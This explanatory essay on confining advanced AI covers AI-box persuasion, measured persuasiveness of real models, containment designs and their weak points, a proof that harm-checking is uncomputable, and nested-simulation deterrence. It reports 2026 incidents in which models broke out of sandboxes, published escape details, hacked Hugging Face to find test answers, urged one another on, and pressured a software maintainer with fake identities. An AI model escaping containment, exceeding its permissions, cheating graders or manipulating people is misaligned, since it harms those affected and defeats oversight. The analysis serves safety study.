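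Armstrong also asks readers to consider an AI that they know, from its design, to be trustworthy, so they can't hope that it is bluffing. But an AI that would carry out a threat to torture millions of people is a very bad candidate for release.

So the argument should not persuade a gatekeeper, though it might well persuade a frightened one. Its premises also point to a more practical danger. An AI that could run millions of faithful copies of Dave could test arguments on them until one worked, and then it would not need to threaten him.

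### How persuasive are real models?

Since 2025, researchers have measured the persuasive power of real models on samples far larger than those in the AI-box games. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,242 people took part in an online quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partners chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent of the time with human persuaders. When that answer was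 wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations. The number of studies was small, and results varied with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation.

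Newer models have since become more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

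| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points on the 100-point scale | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average, once chance was taken into account.

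Much of the AI's lead came from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation on average instead of about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

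*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project, supports the same conclusion. It tested 19 models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the reader, and both made the models less accurate.

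These models beat experts at persuasion over text, and a text-only terminal is the traditional channel for a boxed AI. Slowing the terminal down and shortening the messages might remove that advantage, at least for models like the ones tested. But the gatekeeper would still face something as persuasive as a champion debater, and amateurs playing the AI have won AI-box games.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a promise

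A gatekeeper has resolved beforehand to refuse, whereas participants in the policy experiments had not promised to keep their opinions and lost nothing by changing them. The average shift of 13 points also doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot, and a few easily persuaded gatekeepers are enough for a box to fail. The most relevant figure from Hackenburg and colleagues may be that 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. Those people switched sides, though many may have been only slightly opposed at first.

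AI can also get people to act. In the fourth experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions, which required their names and email addresses. Their two experiments gathered 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

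Changing minds and getting people to act were largely separate skills. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that shifted opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The best strategy for getting signatures was to mix all the techniques, which raised signing by nearly 24 points. The additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause but had not yet acted on it, while the changes of opinion came mostly from people who did not already support it.

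This counts against using the petition results to predict whether an AI could persuade someone to let it out of a box. A resolute gatekeeper resembles someone who opposes the petition, and among such people the AI did better at changing views than at getting signatures. A gatekeeper who privately hopes that the AI is friendly, and wants its help, is closer to the supporters who only needed some encouragement to sign. Opening a box is also a far more serious decision than signing a petition, and might be the most serious one a person ever makes.

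The quiz is the closest to a gatekeeper's position, because following bad advice cost the quiz takers money. Most of them avoided the wrong answer even when Claude argued for it. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude's influence declined over repeated questions, while human persuaders' influence did not. This somewhat supports the idea that gatekeepers get better at resisting persuasion with practice, although answering ten quiz questions is very different from talking for months with a system that remembers its mistakes.

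The effect of persuasion fades, but this gives a gatekeeper only limited protection. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had almost disappeared. Unlike an election campaign, which needs a change of mind to last until polling day, a boxed AI needs it to last only until the gatekeeper has typed a sentence. SoundLogic changed his mind again, but he had already released Tuxedage.

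None of these studies tested whether people would break a promise to refuse. Researchers could do so by having a current model play the AI, paying a few hundred gatekeepers well for holding out, and publishing the share who give in. The result would be more informative about boxing than another hundred thousand opinion ratings. Models have also pressured people outside such experiments. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, one used fake accounts against the maintainer of a real software project.

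### The AI that never asks

On 15 June 2001, nine months before the first AI-box game, Carl Feynman described on the SL4 mailing list how an AI might get out without arguing for its freedom. Another member, Jimmy Wales, had imagined spending half an hour with a boxed superintelligence, with no key to the box and a gun to shoot its processor. Feynman agreed that a box is easy to keep shut if nobody ever intends to open it. But he said a useful jail must be able to release its prisoner, so someone has to decide when to do that.

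In his story, people visit the AI one at a time. The first comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second with advice that saves her marriage. Another comes out with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A fourth has spiritual insights that bring thousands of people peace of mind, and a fifth has the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI is always nice and never asks to leave.

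Then the visitors come back. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the AI is allowed to run a mutual fund. The wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to write to it about further theorems. The spiritual leader's followers hold a vigil on the lawn. The pharmacologist asks for a brain scanner, a chemistry lab and patients so that the AI can cure other illnesses. Feynman asks how long the gatekeeper can hold out, and whether the board of directors, the government or a system administrator with a backup tape would hold out too. Once loose, the AI has billions of dollars, a worldwide reputation and an organised following, and nobody can stop it if it does not stay nice. Feynman concludes that people should build an AI to be friendly in the first place, rather than build it carelessly and try to confine it.

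Feynman suspected that a superintelligence could control minds, but he left this out of the story because some readers would not believe it. The story works without it because everyone in it acts on ordinary motives. The gifts are real, so the visitors are right about what they have received. Most of them ask for one more channel, such as a telephone line or a laboratory, and each request sounds reasonable on its own. Under Yudkowsky's rules, none of these channels would count as a win for the AI, but together they remove most of its confinement. Even a gatekeeper with perfect resolve cannot prevent this if the gatekeeper's employers want the AI out. The AI is released if the board gives permission, and it escapes if the administrator walks off with the tape.

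The visitors' one mistake is to treat a run of good gifts as evidence of what the AI will do when it is free. A dangerous AI that wanted to get out would have good reason to give the same gifts. Some gifts also require more trust than others. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line whoever wrote it, and doctors can test a pill in trials. But people have to trust a fund manager with five billion dollars while the money is already invested.

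Feynman imagined visitors seeing the AI one at a time, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. Those people already get some of the help that AI can give and know roughly what to ask for next, which should strengthen the demand for a more capable model.

A company could respond by letting only its own staff use a powerful new model, but Feynman's story suggests why this might not be enough. The staff would then be the visitors who come out with the gifts, and some of them would also decide whether to open the box.

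## Can a box hold if nobody is persuaded?

If a lab's staff never give in to an AI's arguments, threats or offers, the lab depends entirely on the barriers around the machine. People were designing such barriers on paper long before any AI was capable enough to test them. In 2026, some AIs were capable enough.

### The parts of a box

Bostrom divides the ways of controlling a superintelligence into those that limit what it can do and those that shape its goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises his list. Boxing restricts the AI's sensors, its machinery and the information it exchanges. Stunting gives it poor hardware or poor data, and tripwires shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. Incentives make it depend on rewards that people control. Schemes for isolating an AI mostly use boxing, stunting and tripwires, and often also reset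 the machine at intervals.

The simplest physical barrier is an air gap, which means having no network connection. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that it is harder to maintain than it sounds. Developers may plug in a connection to get round a technical problem, and a program could signal to a receiver outside by varying the radio waves its computer gives off. Shielding against this exists, but mainly the military uses it. An air gap also doesn't stop an AI from falsifying the records of its own test or tampering with the hardware it runs on.

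A stricter box also limits what passes through the terminal. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in a 2012 paper that oracles may be safer than AIs that act freely, but are still dangerous. Yampolskiy, in *Leakproofing the singularity*, graded confinement by how much communication it allows, from unrestricted conversation down to none. He suggested starting with "safe questions", which people could answer themselves, given time. Babcock and colleagues thought the right degree of confinement depends on how intelligent the AI is. They argued that nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI above a certain level of intelligence, and that at a higher level even its log files and test scores need careful handling.

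Limiting the AI's abilities makes every other barrier easier to maintain. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, suggests adding random noise to the AI's internal workings. Noise would probably ruin a long escape plan, because every step has to go right, but a mathematician who wants a proof could still ask many times and keep an attempt that passes a check. Turchin also suggests making the AI too big to leave quickly. A modern AI consists mostly of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run a copy. If a lab let out no more than a gigabyte of data a day, a model of 1,000 gigabytes would take almost three years to copy out, unless it could compress itself.

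Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also proposed returning the oracle to a saved earlier state, ideally after every question. An oracle that remembers nothing cannot learn over months which arguments persuade its gatekeeper. This works only if the oracle has nowhere to leave notes for its later self. Babcock and colleagues therefore require a container to reset the hardware and prevent simultaneous tests from communicating. They also want every test to produce exactly the same behaviour when rerun, so that developers can study a suspicious episode with better instruments. In 2016, no available software met all their requirements.

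Barriers can fail, so someone also has to monitor the AI. Babcock and colleagues want tripwires that halt the AI when it explores parts of its surroundings that it has no legitimate reason to explore. The AI should not be able to remove these tripwires or study them in detail. Turchin would watch for what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, when a previously cooperative AI begins to act against its owners. Following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, he argues that an AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to, so a monitor might catch the decision itself. The chance to catch it might last only a millisecond, and Turchin admitted that most neural networks in 2021 had no thoughts that an outsider could read. Current models are easier to monitor because they usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act.

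### Running the AI under encryption

Lampson's covert channels exist because a program affects the computer it runs on, and an accomplice can measure the effects. In a 2010 LessWrong post, Paul Christiano, now well known for his work on AI alignment, proposed closing such channels with cryptography. His box uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with numbers that it cannot read.

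For example, someone who wants a stranger to add 5 and 8 without learning either number can add a secret 100 to each and hand over 105 and 108. The stranger returns 213, and subtracting 200 gives 13. This method is easy to break and can only add. In 2009, the cryptographer Craig Gentry found a secure scheme that can both add and multiply hidden numbers, which is enough for any computation.

Christiano would encrypt the AI and everything it reads and writes. The computer that runs it performs the same operations whatever the encrypted values are, so the AI cannot send a signal by working harder or faster. Only a second, much simpler machine holds the key. Christiano imagined asking the AI to design a successor and prove that it was safe. The second machine would decrypt the design only if the proof was valid.

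The main drawback of homomorphic encryption is that it typically slows a calculation by a factor of thousands or more, which is prohibitive for models that already fill data centres. Babcock and colleagues class the scheme as heavy containment. People outside the box also can no longer read the AI's reasoning or set tripwires inside it. Encryption would close covert channels about as well as anything could, but the legitimate channel would stay as dangerous as before.

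### Layers of defence

Turchin assumes that every barrier has flaws, so he proposes using many of them. He collects more than 50 measures and arranges them in four levels, like the defences of a nuclear power plant.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | Around an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Fuel too weak for a nuclear explosion | An AI with no drive to improve itself without limit |
| Active monitoring | Rods that drop into the reactor if the reaction speeds up | Circuit breakers that react to a treacherous turn |
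| Escape barriers | A concrete containment building | Isolation from the outside world |
| Remote measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that is already loose |

If four layers each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all four fail together only one time in 10,000. But an AI, unlike reactor fuel, can look for gaps in its containment, and one that is good enough to beat one layer may be good enough to beat them all. Turchin mentions this objection himself and traces it to Yudkowsky. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the AI can beat any barrier of this kind, and that otherwise the layers fail independently. The chance that all four fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or slightly more than 1 percent, about a hundred times the earlier figure. This is a *correlated failure*, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason. A fifth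 layer of the same kind would hardly help, but a different kind of layer, such as a person who reads the logs, might help a lot.

Turchin thinks that such a system could hold an AI of about human ability, but probably not a superintelligence, and that any box will fail if people use it for long enough. He would therefore limit the number of questions. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a lab can ask 1,000 and still have a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, but after 10,000 questions that chance falls to 37 percent. Such a limit might suit an oracle that people consult about curing ageing, but it rules out a product that millions of people use every day.

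### Can a program check an AI in advance?

If a lab could tell beforehand whether an AI would do harm, it would have little need for a box. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can determine this for every AI. They define a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which takes a program *R* and its input *D* and returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people, and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and otherwise lets it run. They grant that somebody has already defined harm in a programming language.

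The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the task of working out from a program and its input whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. If such a checker existed, somebody could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. So when the contrary program receives its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way.

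Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that Harm exists, always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. *T* runs in isolation, so it does no harm by itself. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If *T* runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful part.
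4. Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker without running it. The checker returns "true" exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the checker solves the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

For example, *T* might go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. To judge HaltHarm, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists.

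Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can, and that at least one of its possible actions is harmful. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

But the theorem rules out only a single checker that is right about every program. It may still be possible to prove something about a particular program, especially one designed to be easy to check. The same paper gives the example of a busy beaver, the program that writes the most symbols before it stops among all simple programs of a given size. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. But in 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

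A checker can also avoid the theorem by allowing only programs it has proved safe and blocking all others, including some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues would not count this as containment, because their definition requires a control method to allow whatever is harmless, but a lab might well accept it. The theorem also doesn't apply if the operators will switch the program off after an hour. *T* then either stops within the hour or never leads to harm, and the checker can find out which by running *T* in isolation for an hour.

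Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that this won't help with a superintelligence, because its makers would write it in a general-purpose language and its input would be the state of the world. But a general-purpose language doesn't rule out verification. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, wrote it in C, and in 2009 they completed a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification. The state of the world is a much bigger problem. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to people, and a current model consists of billions of learned numbers that nobody arranged to be easy to check. So proving that a superintelligence is harmless looks hopeless at present, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with the halting problem. It is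 more realistic to prove something about the box, such as that a program inside it cannot send data over a certain connection.

### What a sandbox holds

A sandbox for a current model often holds only the model's tools, whereas the traditional picture puts the AI itself inside the box. The model's weights stay on other servers, which compute its output. When the model writes a command, such as one to open a file, separate software passes it to the sandbox, which carries it out and returns the result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that execute a model's actions.

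A model whose commands reach beyond the sandbox still runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can stop it by shutting them down. To keep running after that, the model would have to copy its weights to a computer that the developer does not control. But it can do a lot of harm without copying its weights, so the developer needs one barrier around the weights and another around the tools.

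### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of an earlier version of the model. Testers gave it a secured sandbox computer, and a simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. It did both without persuading anyone, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of how it had escaped on several obscure but public websites.

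The system had been instructed to get out, so doing so was not an escape in the usual sense of defying a gatekeeper. Nobody had permitted the publication, however, and the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, counts only the publication as the incident.

The sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights. Anthropic said the model had not fully escaped containment, because it had shown no ability to reach its weights or the company's internal systems. But it called the model's skill at getting round safeguards potentially dangerous. Anthropic had also seen a few dozen significant incidents while its own staff were using the model. It was fairly confident that in all such cases the model had been recklessly pursuing its assigned task, with no hidden goal. After changes to the training, the final version still did this sometimes, but much less often.

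In outside testing, the model could escape sandboxes that had known flaws or configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date. This suggests that ordinary good maintenance helps. However, the result is only a minimum estimate of what the model could do, because its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process.

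### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never intended to release. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse such work in order to measure the most they could do.

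The sandboxes had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI meant to keep agents on different tasks apart. But the agents exchanged messages, got onto the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandboxes, so this was an escape, at least by their tools.

The agents did not need to persuade a human, but they did influence one another. One agent stopped because it recognised that the next action would be unauthorised, then resumed when another agent wrote "GO". Some others refused to take part.

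The tasks help explain why the agents went so far. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident came from this group. Most of the agents had already found a correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. They were wrong, and the intrusion did not improve their scores. Babcock and colleagues imagined a very similar case in 2016, in which a Mario-playing agent breaks out of its game to get more points.

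The isolation also deliberately let the models reach an internal service that they needed for their work. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, that service had to be either trustworthy or confined too.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Staff had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what that behaviour meant. The company had monitors that read models' chains of thought but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It has since moved risky work into more isolated sandboxes and made such monitoring compulsory when it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

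### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. In a security test, it had asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places these in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

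In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused. A member of the public also grew suspicious and opened the code only inside an isolated environment.

AISI's sandbox separated the agents from its other systems, and this was not an escape, because no agent tried to break out. They didn't need to, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access, partly so that they could download tools. But it was the only one of the three events in which a model tried to persuade a human, and the attempt failed. People who review public software can inspect the code, discuss it with others and take their time, none of which Yudkowsky's gatekeepers could do. AISI was less comfortable, noting that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that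 would reliably stop a more capable agent.

It is unclear how far the model thought its actions were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. This makes OpenAI's confidence in monitoring look a little optimistic, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may find a plausible excuse there. OpenAI's agents were more open, and sometimes wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised.

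Anthropic first responded that the incident showed a need for a broader conversation about testing agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic published an investigation of what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment, and acknowledged that the unsanctioned actions had affected real people and organisations. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) said that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

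### Boxes that nobody had closed

Some boxes failed in 2026 because they were open by mistake. In four security tests that the same outside partner had built for Anthropic, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems as a result. Meta disclosed a similar error with one of its own models.

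Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had been lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were connected by accident, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose. He said all of them lacked proper monitoring.

He is right to separate them, because they show different things about barriers. Only OpenAI's models got through a barrier that their testers wanted to keep shut. The other cases show how often people leave a box open, which better engineering inside the box would not fix. The incidents also don't give a failure rate. Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Such failures may be rare per test, but labs run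 a very large number of tests.

AISI has since tried a different kind of box, in which language models simulate the entire scenario, including the targets. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute used this kind of box to test whether the model would make the same sort of attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

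## Can an AI be kept in nested simulated worlds?

AISI's simulated tests give a model imaginary targets so that its attacks can't hurt anyone. Since the 1990s, people have proposed a similar but much larger setup, in which an AI would run inside an entire simulated world and, if it got out, would only enter another one. In a *nested simulation*, the AI might never be sure that it had reached the real world.

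### The Matrioshka brain

People who write about nested containment sometimes use the image of Russian dolls, which also gives the Matrioshka brain its name. The Matrioshka brain, however, is a design for a computer, not a way to confine an AI. Robert Bradbury imagined surrounding a star with nested shells of computers. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on waste heat from the shell inside it. Boing Boing's *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres* explains that each shell is cooler than the one inside it, until the outermost is nearly as cold as interstellar space.

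Bradbury (1999) argued in *Matrioshka Brains* that advanced civilisations would inevitably build Matrioshka brains if the universe was old enough. In *Matrioshka Brain*, a paper in an undergraduate physics journal, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) calculated that one could generate 9 × 10¹⁸ times more power than the leading supercomputer of the day, but that building it would take more resources than people have. The shells are nested only to reuse heat, so an AI running on them would be no more confined than one in an ordinary data centre.

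### A proposal from 1999

Bradbury also made one of the earliest known proposals for keeping an AI in a simulated world. On 24 October 1999, he read Skye Howard's suggestion on the Extropians list to try out new devices on a simulated human body. In *Preventing AI Breakout*, Bradbury (1999) replied that the same method might partly solve the problem of controlling an AI that rewrites itself, which had worried him greatly. In a simulation, the AI would change more slowly, so people could watch it, and they could suspend or delete it if it tried to sabotage anything outside. He had only one simulated world in mind. He also asked whether the AI could discover that its world was simulated, and how to make sure everybody kept such AIs in simulations.

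The same day, Yudkowsky replied that people had already discussed the idea, so Bradbury's message was probably not the first. Matt Gingell pointed to an older forerunner, Stanisław Lem's 1971 story *Non Serviam*, in which a researcher watches simulated beings debate the nature of God.

Within two days, people on the list had made most of the arguments still used today. Yudkowsky thought an AI smarter than a human genius would notice that someone had designed it, work out what its makers were like and why they had confined it, and then argue its way out. Bradbury replied that his AI would evolve through random changes and selection, as people did, and that its keepers could disguise any interference as chance. Sandberg imagined an AI in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Because the grid alone would explain everything the AI saw, the AI would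 have no reason to believe in a world outside.

Finney thought that a simulation could hold an AI in principle, but that a very clever AI might notice any shortcuts the simulation's makers had taken. Avoiding shortcuts might require billions of years of simulated evolution. John Clark objected that an AI brought up in a cartoon world would be less intelligent than a rival's AI brought up in the real one.

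Finney also made a more damaging objection, which doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. People build an AI to help with their own problems, and it needs to know a great deal about the real world to give them good advice. An AI that knew that much would "basically know the whole story anyway".

### Hiding the outside world

People have proposed simulated worlds for two purposes. The first is to prevent the AI from learning that anything exists outside the simulation. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating advanced AI inside a simulated world and letting in no information about our world. He called this a leakproof singularity, and Yampolskiy's paper on confinement takes its title from the phrase. Chalmers recognised that if nothing could leak out either, the simulation would be pointless, because nobody could observe it.

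In the same year, Jacob Cannell (2010), in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, proposed raising a community of AIs who believe they are human and so would not try to escape, because they would not suspect they were confined. The people running the simulation could pause or rewind it and listen to the AIs' thoughts. One reader compared the plan to ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant adult. Another expected the AI to persuade its creators to release it, and Cannell replied that it would not try to persuade creators it did not suspect existed.

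Cannell returned to the idea twelve years later in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), which proposes using simulated worlds to find out which AI designs produce unselfish minds. The AIs would grow up in a low-technology fantasy world where magic replaces engineering, and they would have no words for computation or simulation. In the final test, the AI that has won power over its world must choose between keeping that power and giving up its own life to bring everyone else back.

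Cannell argues that even a brilliant mind can't discover much without the knowledge that a civilisation has built up. If the mathematician John von Neumann had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might have become another Plato at best, and more likely a farmer. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's argument from intelligence alone. It also partly answers Finney, because the AI in the fantasy world never has to be useful. Once a design has passed, its makers can train a new AI of the same design on knowledge of the real world. But they would then be relying on a design that produced kindness in a fantasy world to produce it again in an AI that knows about the real one.

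The larger difficulty is that today's leading models learn from human writing, which describes computers, simulations and the companies that build AI. Cannell himself says that nobody should try to hold an AI in a simbox if it has absorbed much of the internet and knows about simulations. His plan therefore requires a different kind of AI, one that starts with almost no knowledge.

### Leaving the AI in doubt

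The other purpose is to make the AI behave well everywhere by telling it about simulations but leaving it unsure whether it is in one. *Matrioshka Testing*, a post on a forum for scientific speculation, describes a simple version but offers no evidence that it would work. In this scheme, the keepers put an AI in a simulated world for a million subjective years. They tell it that the world may be a simulation, and that if so, they will judge it by how it treats humans. If it behaves badly, they delete it and start again. If it behaves well, they move it to another simulated world and repeat the warning. After *N* worlds, they release it into the real one and tell it the same thing.

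The AI then faces a gamble. Suppose there are ten simulated levels and one real one, all eleven look alike, and the AI remembers nothing that would help it tell them apart. If it considers every level equally likely, the odds that it is in the real one are 1 to 10. Let *G* be what it gains by betraying people in the real world instead of behaving, and *L* what it loses if it does so in a simulation and its keepers punish it. On average, betrayal pays only if

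(1/11) × *G* > (10/11) × *L*, or *G* > 10*L*.

So the gain would have to be more than ten times the penalty.

If the AI observes something that is 1,000 times more likely in the real world than in a simulation, the odds are multiplied by 1,000 and become 100 to 1 in favour of the real world. Betrayal is now the better choice unless the penalty is more than 100 times the gain. To restore the original odds, the keepers would need 10,000 simulated levels. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise that number to ten million, so keepers can't add levels as fast as an AI can collect clues.

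The calculation treats each level separately, but in *Matrioshka Testing* the levels come one after another, and a betrayal in any of them ends the series. An AI that always betrays would never get past the first. If it instead betrays at random, with probability *p* in each level, its chance of reaching the real world and betraying people there is *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance peaks at about 3.5 percent, when *p* is 1/11, and the keepers then have a 61 percent chance of catching the AI in a simulation first. For the AI, any such risk is still worth taking only if *G* is more than 10*L*.

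All of this depends on the levels looking alike to the AI. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which studies how agents should choose when they can forget what they knew, notes that testing AI in simulations relies on the same assumption. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) also assumes that a good enough simulation will leave an AI unable to tell whether it is in one. Weatherson's objection to equal odds applies too, since an AI might accept that it could be in any level and still refuse to consider the levels equally likely.

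### Rolf Nelson's promise

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed creating this doubt without first building a simulation. He described the idea on a blog that includes the post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In one version, Alice and Bob flip a coin to decide who will build an AI. Alice would build a friendly one, but Bob would build a rogue by mistake. Alice publicly promises that if she wins, her AI will create a copy of Bob's rogue and show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won. If the copy turns against people, the friendly AI will switch it off. If Bob wins, his rogue can't tell whether it is the original or the copy.

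Nelson gave the rogue a payoff of 1 for taking over the world without regard for people, 0.999 for taking over but leaving them reasonable freedom, and 0 if the friendly AI switches it off. In the terms used above, *G* is 0.001 and *L* is 0.999. Sparing people lowers the rogue's payoff by only 0.001, so it should spare them if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is the copy, which means odds of less than 999 to 1 that it is in the real world. With these payoffs, an AI that had passed through ten levels and then made the observation that raised its odds to 100 to 1 would still behave.

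Nelson's scheme therefore has some chance of working if an AI could spare people while giving up almost nothing. But the payoff of 0.999 is an assumption. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that the resources people control would be very useful to an AI early in its expansion, in which case sparing people might mean giving up much more.

Nelson listed several ways in which the scheme could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was real. Its makers, sure that they were not in a simulation, might have programmed it to assume the same. Its goals might concern only what exists outside any simulation. Before observing the world, it could also commit to ignoring all such threats, much as a gatekeeper can commit to ignoring the threat in Armstrong's story, which makes the gatekeeper doubt whether they are outside a simulation. Nelson thought the chance of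 success was small but not negligible, and he admitted that no human would accept the argument.

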